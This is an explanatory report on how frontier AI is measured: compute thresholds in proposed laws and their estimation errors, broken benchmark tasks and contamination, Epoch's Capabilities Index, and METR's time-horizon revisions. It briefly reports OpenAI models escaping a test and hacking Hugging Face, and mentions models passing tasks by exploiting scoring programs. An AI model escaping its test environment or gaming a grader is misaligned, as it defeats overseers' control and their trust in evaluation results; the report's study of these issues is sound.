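In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft US federal safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Sacks argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he said the threshold was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed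 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Kaplan's disclosure came four days later. Most of the 2026 Claude models exceed the threshold by less than a factor of ten, and the largest training run in Epoch's data is about 50 times the threshold. Some unreleased models may well be near 10^27. But a legislator who accepted Sacks's ratio and raised the threshold tenfold, expecting it to still cover every leading model with plenty of room, would have excluded most of that year's Claude releases. Sacks's other argument, that more and more small companies will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, is much stronger and does not depend on the ratio.

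Proposals for international agreements face a similar problem. backslashN points to one called Plan A, which would let countries publish advances in training methods because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous and a secret project is easier to hide. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He supposed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient. Matching it would then take 10^26 FLOP, and a stronger model would take more. On those guesses, a plan to monitor runs of that size could still work, but only just, and further efficiency gains would bring the requirement below 10^26 FLOP.

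### Forecasting how many models a threshold will catch

A regulator with thirty staff needs to know whether a compute threshold will cover ten models or three hundred. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) tried to estimate this number for the EU threshold and for the 10^26 threshold in the Diffusion Framework, which was still official policy when they wrote. They projected the total compute developers would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes in proportions based on past data, much of it from Epoch. Several inputs were uncertain, such as the largest model's share of the total, so they repeated the calculation with many combinations of values and reported the range of results.

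One forecast is that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have exceeded 10^26 (both 90% intervals). The number of new models above each threshold is also forecast to grow each year, which supports Sacks's point about fixed thresholds.

Suppose now that all the compute figures behind the forecast are twice the true values. The proportions between models stay the same, but every model is half as large as it appears. Counting the models that are truly above 10^25 then means counting those with an estimate above 2 × 10^25. Kumar and Manning's intervals show how quickly the count falls as the threshold rises: by a factor of 2.1 to 2.3 for each tenfold increase. A twofold increase is about 0.3 of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so the count falls by a factor of

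2.1^0.3 to 2.3^0.3 ≈ 1.25 to 1.28.

The forecast for the EU threshold drops from 103–306 models to roughly 80–246. The same percentage drop at the higher threshold gives about 35–119 instead of 45–148, though the true drop there is probably somewhat larger, because there are fewer models towards the top of the range. A regulator would notice losing a fifth of its expected caseload, but the shift is small compared with the forecast interval, whose upper end is about three times its lower end. The error can also be expressed as time. If the compute of frontier models doubles about every five months, estimates that are double the true values put the forecast roughly five months ahead.

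Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor doesn't change which models are covered, because the ratios stay the same. But the threshold depends on a single model, so if analysts overestimate only the largest run threefold, the threshold triples for every other model. A legislature that adopted such a rule would need the developer's own records of the largest run, not a public estimate.

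### How errors affect one model and many

Consider a model with an estimated training compute of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the California threshold. Suppose that the error is lognormal, which means that it follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, and that its typical size is a factor of three. About two thirds of such estimates are then within a factor of three of the truth, and an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. The chance that the model is really below the threshold is

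P = Φ(log(10^26 / (2 × 10^26)) / log 3) = Φ(−0.63) ≈ 26%,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If estimates also run twofold high, the best guess for the model falls to exactly 10^26 and the chance rises to 50%.

If a model's compute estimate is twice the threshold and unbiased, the chance that the model is actually below the threshold is about 15% when Epoch grades the estimate "confident", 31% when it is "likely" and 37% when it is "speculative". GPT-4 is a real example of the speculative case, with an estimate about twice the EU threshold. If such estimates are typically double the true value, the chance is 50% for every grade, because the corrected estimate is at the threshold, however narrow its interval.

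A count of models above a threshold can be fairly accurate even when many individual models are misclassified. Suppose the threshold is 10^26, and 40 models have estimates of 2 × 10^26 while another 40 have estimates of 5 × 10^25, all with independent errors that are typically a factor of three. On average, 26% of the higher group are actually below the threshold, which removes about 10.6 models from the count, and 26% of the lower group are actually above it, which adds 10.6. The expected count is therefore still 40, and the true count typically differs from that by about 4 in either direction, even though roughly 21 of the 80 models are on the wrong side.

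If every estimate is also double the true value, half of the higher group and 90% of the lower group are really below the threshold, so the expected number above it is 20 + 4 = 24. With 800 models instead of 80, the random spread shrinks from 10% of the count to 3%, but the expected number above the threshold is about 240, while 400 models have estimates above it.

The example has equal groups on both sides of the threshold, so the independent errors cancel unusually well. In reality, small models outnumber large ones, so errors push more models above a threshold than below it, and the count is too high even if the average error is zero. If the number of models falls with size as it does in Kumar and Manning's forecast, independent errors of a factor of three inflate the count by only about 7%, while a shared twofold overestimate inflates it by about 26%. An agency planning its workload can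 therefore tolerate quite poor estimates of individual models, provided they are not mostly wrong in the same direction.

### Is compute the right thing to measure?

Some critics would object to these thresholds even if everyone knew every model's compute exactly, because they think the link between compute and ability has weakened. When the EU drafted its Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's joint article, and more pretraining reliably meant a better model. The article compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built by training GPT-4o to reason at length. GPT-4o scored 48% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so it would push a model over a threshold only if the model was already within 10% of it. Part of the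 gain came from letting o1-high think for longer when it answered, which uses no training compute.

Distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher), is harder still for a compute threshold to capture. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools such as a web browser or a coding environment. The article argues that periodically updating a threshold could account for better pretraining algorithms but not for these changes, because nobody knows how much ability each new use of compute adds.

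Defenders of compute thresholds, including Kumar and Manning, reply that a threshold only has to work as an initial filter, picking out the models that deserve a closer look. Epoch AI's article accepts much of this argument. Developers allocate compute before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies. A test of dangerous abilities, by contrast, can't be run until the model exists. A filter can be wrong about many models and still be useful, as long as the closer look corrects its mistakes.

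A closer look can correct the error when the filter wrongly catches a model, but a model that the filter misses never gets one unless the law provides another route to review. This makes the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP a more serious problem for California than for the EU, where the threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate a model for other reasons. It is also a reason to set the threshold low and keep the first duties light, which is roughly what the EU does with notification, although Sacks would object to the cost for small companies.

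AI companies have begun to discuss limits that do not rely on compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that each company adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss and stop at each one until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss measures what the training achieved, so a company could not stay under the limit just by using a more efficient method that needs fewer operations. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would miss the kind of gain that separated o1-high from GPT-4o.

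California may make its own compute threshold less important. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen it after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A state review followed in November and recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Regulators would not need a compute estimate to decide which developers the baseline standards cover. These are still proposals. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom was planning an executive order in early December so that agencies could start preparing for the new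 laws before the legislature had passed them.

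## How do faulty benchmark tasks distort scores, rankings and composite indices?

Regulators who move away from compute will need other evidence of what a model can do, and most of it comes from benchmarks. Unlike a compute estimate, a benchmark score is based on the model's actual answers, but the people who write the tasks, answer keys and grading programs make mistakes. A broken item is a task whose answer key, test or instructions are wrong, so that its score misstates the model's ability. In 2026 OpenAI judged about 30% of a leading coding benchmark to be broken, and Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in its own mathematics benchmark.

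### Faults that lower scores and faults that raise them

Many faulty tasks come from reusing material made for another purpose. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the fixes the projects adopted. The model reads a report and changes the code, and it gets credit only if the new code passes every one of the tests, which the model has not seen. The projects' programmers wrote those tests to check their own fixes, so they had no reason to allow for other correct ones.

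Some benchmark tests are too strict. In a task from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function that the original programmers called get_annotation, but the task description never mentions it. A model that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original fix dealt with three bugs but the description covers only one, so models often fix that bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two. A wrong answer key also causes correct work to be marked as failure, and all of these errors make the score too low.

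Weak tests make scores too high. One task in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, requires a model to tell each manager what equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) submitted replies that gave the right totals but the wrong answer about the budget, and the grading program gave them full credit. They also cite UTBoost, a project that added tests to SWE-bench and exposed incorrect fixes that the original tests had accepted.

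Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, also raises scores. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its tasks come from public code that AI companies use for training.

### OpenAI's two audits

In 2024 OpenAI tried to clean up SWE-bench by having software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. This became a standard test for new models, and OpenAI used it to track capabilities under its safety policy. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

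OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. In another 26, the tests covered features missing from the description, and the remaining 7 had other problems.

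The 59.4% figure is the share of flawed tasks among those OpenAI audited, not in the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, and a task that rejects correct solutions is much more likely to end up in such a group. The audit confirmed flaws in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%.

The true share of faulty tasks may be higher, because the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. Few of those can have tests that are much too strict, since o3 solved them consistently. But o3 would also have passed tests weak enough to accept bad solutions, so the engineers would not have reviewed those tasks. The 16% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of tasks with faults that lower scores, but not of the share with faults that raise them.

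As models improve, flawed tasks can make up a larger share of their failures. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model that scores 30% fails 350 tasks, so the flawed ones could account for at most 23% of its failures. For a model that scores 80.9%, they could account for up to 86%. Someone looking only at the scores might conclude that AI progress in coding was stalling, when models were running out of tasks they could pass.

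GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, taken from the web framework Django, need a parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not clearly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks. This shows that contamination happened at three competing companies, but not how much it raised their models' scores, because OpenAI does not report the share of tasks on which the questioning worked, and a model may have memorized a fix that it could have written anyway.

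OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited this benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code examined each of these several times before a researcher made the final judgement, and five engineers reviewed each task separately. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

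The filter covered successful attempts as well as failures, so this audit could also find weak tests. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. This suggests that AI reviewers are better at noticing tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work, although one audit is limited evidence.

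Models can pass some broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means that a model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers called all but 482 tasks broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. They attributed about 69 broken tasks to weak tests, which still leaves at least 36 passes to explain. Models may have guessed what the hidden tests required from the style of the surrounding code, or remembered it, though OpenAI had found contamination to be much rarer in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. Subtracting the broken share from 100% therefore gives only a rough estimate of the highest possible score.

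### Corrections to other benchmarks

Benchmark makers can badly underestimate their own error rate, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before release. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20, which Epoch AI compared to the rates in other major benchmarks. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a new version, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

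Epoch chose the sample at random, but its first estimate was still too low by a factor of eight. Random sampling prevents the kind of misreading that is easy to make with the 59.4% figure, but it does not help if reviewers overlook errors. The reviewers evidently overlooked most of the errors in these problems, which take a specialist hours or days to solve. Scores rose on the new version and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements.

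Researchers rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from experts in many fields. They confirmed only 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose text or answer had been wrong.

MMLU, an older multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, has a lower error rate. Gema and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), rechecked 5,700 questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5% contain an error. A model that scores 90% fails only 10% of the questions, so errors could still account for more than half of its failures. Error rates also vary widely by subject, and 57% of the virology questions they checked had errors.

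In a November 2026 audit, Xiao and Cai examined nine benchmarks that are closer to the work of government. In these, a model applies written rules to a case, for example to work out how much tax someone owes. For three of the benchmarks, they collected answers from Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, and graded the same answers before and after fixing the benchmark, so any change in the score must come from the fixes.

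The largest change came from a single line of code in the grading program for a LegalBench tax task. The program deleted decimal points, so it read a correct answer of $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. It also rejected every answer when the right amount was zero. Fixing both faults raised each model's accepted answers from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, and moved GPT-6 Luna from first place to last.

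In another benchmark, ConditionalQA, the grading program left out questions for which a model had submitted no valid answer. Of the 285 questions, this excluded 53 for Gemma and 24 for Luna. Counting them as failures lowered Gemma's score from 58.0% to 47.2% and Luna's from 52.3% to 47.9%, which put Luna ahead of Gemma. Haiku had submitted a valid answer to every question, so its score stayed at 58.6%.

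| Benchmark | Faults found | What happened after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 82 of 500 tasks (16%), plus contamination | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| SWE-Bench Pro | About 30% of 731 tasks | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| MMLU | About 6.5% of questions | A rechecked set of 5,700 questions |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1,143 of 2,500 questions revised, 689 uncertain | Scores rose 7–10 points on average |
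| FrontierMath | 42% of problems | Scores rose; ranking broadly similar |
| RuleArena Tax | 27 of 300 answers | Scores rose 5–8 points; same ranking |
| LegalBench tax task | Grading program | Scores rose by over 80 points; ranking changed |
| ConditionalQA | Grading program | Scores fell by up to 11 points; ranking changed |

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable because the auditors defined faults differently and some searched more thoroughly than others. They also tended to audit benchmarks that already looked suspicious or had open code to inspect. Xiao and Cai warn that their cases do not give an error rate for any whole benchmark, and they collected only one answer per question from each model. Epoch began publishing its own benchmark reviews in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In a batch later that month, it rated one benchmark as verified and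 three as flawed, and did not have enough information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

Rankings usually stay the same when a fault affects every model equally. If no model can pass a certain 16% of the tasks, each score falls to 84% of what it should be. The order can change when the fault's effect depends on something else about the model, such as how it writes numbers or what it has memorised. In an example based on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 418 are sound and 82 are flawed. Model A solves 92% of the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones, so it scores 76.9%. Model B solves only 88% of the sound tasks but has memorised solutions to 31 flawed ones, the same number of almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. It scores 79.8% and ranks above Model A.

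An error in one step of a benchmark task can also affect a model's answers to later steps. OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, includes the results of earlier steps in later questions, and some of those results were wrong. In a modified version of the task, Haiku gave 50 acceptable answers out of 69 with the original results, 68 with corrected results, and 69 with no results supplied. The other two models performed about the same with the original results as with the corrected ones, so some models are evidently more likely than others to rely on a wrong result.

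### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores

A composite index should make any one faulty benchmark less important. Whether it does depends on how the index combines the scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the ECI:

expected score = σ(slope × (model ability − benchmark difficulty)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The model's ability is its ECI. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as models become more capable. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4 in Epoch's example, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

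Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. This is possible because some models have been tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose developers tested an old model on benchmarks A and B, and a new model on B and C. The two models can be compared on B, and their results there also connect A with C, even though neither model was tested on both. Epoch calls this stitching benchmarks together, and has used it to put about 200 models and 40 benchmarks on one scale.

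The logit of a score makes the comparison easier to calculate. It is the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit undoes the sigmoid, so the difference between two models' logits on a benchmark, divided by the benchmark's slope, is the difference in their ability. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of about 1, and 88% about 2. If the old model scores 50% on B, the new one scores 73%, and the slope is 0.1, the new model is about 10 points more capable.

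If no model can pass 16% of the tasks in B, the share OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, each model gets 84% of the score it would get on a sound version of the benchmark. A strong model scores 75.6% instead of 90%, and a weak one scores 25.2% instead of 30%.

| | True score | Logit | Observed score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 90% | 2.197 | 75.6% | 1.131 |
| Weak model | 30% | −0.847 | 25.2% | −1.088 |
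| Gap | 60 points | 3.04 | 50.4 points | 2.22 |

The gap between the strong and weak models shrinks by 0.83 logits, or 27%, because the strong model's logit falls by 1.07 and the weak model's by only 0.24. This reduction equals about 4 ECI points with a slope of 0.21, or about 10 with a slope of 0.08.

The distortion is much worse between two strong models. True scores of 98% and 90% are 1.70 logits apart. With the same broken tasks, the models score 82.3% and 75.6%, only 0.41 logits apart, so the difference shrinks by three quarters. Broken tasks therefore do the most damage to comparisons between the newest models, which attract the most attention.

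ECI's formula assumes that a capable enough model will score close to 100%, and it has no term for a ceiling at 84%. When the strongest models' scores level off at that ceiling, fitting the formula makes the benchmark look harder or less sensitive to capability than it is, or makes the models look less capable than they are.

### When many benchmarks dilute an error, and when they do not

When many benchmarks overlap, a faulty one is more likely to distort its own estimated difficulty and slope than the models' capability scores. If twenty other benchmarks agree on how capable the models are, for example, Epoch would publish a wrong difficulty for the faulty benchmark, but the ECI scores would stay almost right. This is better than having the error distort the ECI scores.

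Any error the adjustment does not remove is averaged with the model's other results. Before any adjustment, the faulty benchmark places the strong model 1.07 logits too low, or about 5 ECI points at a slope of 0.21. In a plain average over ten equally informative benchmarks, this would lower the model's index by 0.5 points. With only four, it would lower it by 1.3. Epoch leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes the most exposed models, but a new model that barely qualifies is still much more exposed than one with thirty results. A difference of 1.3 points can matter at the top of the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts the three leading models at 166, 164 and 162.

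A benchmark error can distort scores more when few benchmarks link the models being compared. In the example with benchmarks A, B and C, suppose there are a hundred old models and a hundred new ones, and B is the only benchmark used to test models from both groups. If B has a hidden ceiling, every new model's score falls relative to every old model's, even if the new model was never tested on B. More results on A and C would help estimate the positions within each group more precisely, but they would not correct the distance between the groups, so the scores would have narrower intervals and still be wrong.

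Real data has a similar weakness, though a less extreme one. Developers rarely run old benchmarks on new models, because everyone expects a score near 100%. When outside researchers rebuilt the index with more benchmarks and added groups of people as test-takers, they had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and several of the older question-answering tests had no scores from frontier models. The long-run trend therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks happened to be in use when one generation of models replaced another. Anthropic's version of the index combines internal and public benchmarks. Its links to the public data are sparse, according to a set of notes called *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

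A small error can also spread through the two models that define the scale. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them. Suppose faulty tasks make Claude 3.5 Sonnet look 10% closer to GPT-5 than it is, and all other results are sound. Epoch would still call that distance 20 points, so each point would stand for less ability. A model that should score 160 would get 161.1, and one that should score 170 would get 172.2. Because Epoch treats the two models' positions as exact, uncertainty about the distance between them appears only in the other models' published intervals, and only as far as the statistical model allows for it.

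Averaging also fails when benchmarks share a fault. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both reuse the histories of software projects, and both have tests that are too strict because programmers wrote them for one particular fix. An index that included ten such benchmarks would reproduce their shared error almost in full. Contamination can have the same effect across otherwise unrelated benchmarks. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, so the ECI may understate how far these models are behind the best closed ones. Developers may also report only their good scores. Epoch's own tests and independent leaderboards limit this bias because they include bad results too.

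Correcting a benchmark can also distort an index. When Epoch AI released the new FrontierMath, it retested a selection of notable models. If an index treated the old and new versions as one benchmark, the retested models would gain points over those with only an old score, and if most of the retested models were recent, AI progress would seem to speed up. In simulations, Epoch could detect a real doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, and a false speed-up could appear just as quickly. An index can avoid this by treating the two versions as separate benchmarks, as long as enough models have taken both.

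### How the index changed in 2026

Epoch changed the method twice in 2026. Earlier in the year, it stopped giving separate scores to different configurations of the same model, such as different reasoning modes, and began to use each model's best result on each benchmark, as Aigazine reported. This comes closer to measuring what a model can do when someone sets it up well, but it also favours models that people have tested in many configurations. If four configurations are equally good and each result has a random error of about 2 percentage points, the best of the four will be about 2 points too high on average, while the score of a model tested once will not be inflated in this way.

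In November, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, with Emilia Álvarez, 2026) introduced the second change, a version that calculates a range of plausible abilities for each model. The published ECI is now the average of that range, with an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time if the statistical model is right. The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less influence. A constant ceiling is not noise, however, so the intervals do not account for it.

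Within two weeks, a forum post by Tim H (2026), *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identified the treatment of perfect scores as a weak point. The Bayesian model cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of 99.9% matters because small differences near 100% are large in logits. A score of 99.9% has a logit of 6.9, while 99% has a logit of 4.6. At a slope of 0.21, that difference is worth 11 ECI points if one reads ability directly from the curve. The actual calculation allows for noise, which reduces the effect.

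On a benchmark of 100 tasks, one wrong answer in the key lowers a perfect score to 99%. Epoch requires four scores in the middle range before it includes a model, but it keeps all of that model's scores, including those near the top, where one bad task makes the most difference.

It is unclear how far either change moved the published scores. Epoch recalculates all scores together when new results come in, so a model's score can shift even if the method hasn't changed and nobody has retested the model. Claude Fable 5.1 has an ECI of 164 in Lee's analysis and 166 in the newsletter of 23 October, which appeared before the Bayesian version. Two points was also the gap between first and second place in Lee's ranking, and when Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Someone who took one model's score from the earlier publication and another's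 from the later one could rank them in the wrong order, so a comparison between close competitors needs scores from the same calculation.

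## How far did METR's time horizon move when its data and model were revised?

METR revised its time horizons twice in early 2026. In January it changed the tasks, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%. In March it fixed a mistake in its statistical model, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January revision matters more for forecasts because it also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

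### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For three times of one, two and four hours, this is the cube root of their product, or two hours. An ordinary average would give 2 hours 20 minutes, and METR estimates that using ordinary averages throughout would make the times about 25% longer. If nobody completes or attempts a task, a researcher estimates its length.

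An AI model then attempts each task several times, with tools and limits on time and text. METR used to run about eight attempts per task and now runs six. Each attempt passes or fails, and staff check for passes the model got by exploiting the scoring program.

METR then fits its curve of success against task length to each model separately. METR writes the curve with the 50% horizon, h, and the slope, β, as its two numbers:

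p = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and σ is the sigmoid that Epoch also uses in the ECI. The fitting program looks for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Because some tasks are near-copies of each other, METR groups them into families and gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

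The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a fitted curve with a slope of about 0.6. With a slope of 1, its 80% horizon would have been three hours. Because both horizons come from the same curve, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon if the improvement flattens the curve.

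METR calculates the confidence intervals by repeating the fit on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts. It estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against their release dates.

### January 2026: new tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It also revised the human time for 26 of the changed tasks. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or were easy to pass by cheating. METR retested 14 of the 33 models that had a horizon under the old version. The table shows seven of them, with horizons in minutes.

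| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Six of the new figures are inside the old 95% confidence intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose old interval ran from 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. METR moved its tests to different software at the same time, but this seems to have made little difference. When METR ran the new tasks on both systems, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes on one and 119 minutes on the other.

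METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. The revision is therefore more like changing the basket of goods in a price index than correcting a typing error. Neither figure for GPT-5 is simply wrong, but comparing one model's old figure with another's new one could be badly misleading.

The revision lowered the time horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The first change is a drop of about a fifth, which METR describes as 20% faster progress, but it means 26% more doublings per year.

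The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, or about seven months. METR reused its old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them, so the unchanged figure offers limited reassurance. The seven-month trend that Hobbs and colleagues reprinted for the OECD is still METR's estimate for the whole period, but it is misleading when used as the current pace.

The new version is weakest on long tasks. It has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but only five of them have measured human times, down from six. METR's staff or outside experts estimated the other 26. Adding long tasks narrowed the uncertainty intervals, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the intervals treat every human time as exact, so they leave out any error in the estimated times. In a note on the measure's limits, METR credits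 a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the point that if staff systematically misjudge how long these tasks take, METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

### March 2026: a mistake in the curve

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake involving regularisation, a common technique that penalises extreme values when fitting a model. The fitting program was supposed to find the h and β that best explained the results. In fact it maximised

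10 × (fit to the results) − β²,

so it gave up some accuracy to keep the slope small, and every curve came out slightly too flat.

A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong model and lowers that of a weak one. Suppose that the results fix a model's success rate on one-hour tasks, and that the penalty reduces the slope from 0.65 to 0.6. If a strong model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, its success rate drops to 50% only on longer tasks. With a flatter curve, the rate drops more slowly as tasks get longer, so the horizon rises from 8.4 hours to 10.1. A weak model that passes only 20% of one-hour tasks reaches 50% only on shorter tasks. With a flatter curve, those tasks must be shorter still, so the horizon falls from 7.1 minutes to 6.0.

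The real calculation uses all the tasks at once, but the same thing happens. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon and longer than a weak model's, so the curve pivots around them and the 50% point moves away from them. The penalty therefore raised the newest models' horizons and widened the gap between old and new models. It also generally lowered 80% horizons. METR fixed this by replacing the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

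### What else could move the numbers

After finding one mistake, METR looked for other choices that might matter as much. Its analysis of 20 March 2026 focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, so its estimate depended most on assumptions about the few longest tasks.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
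| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

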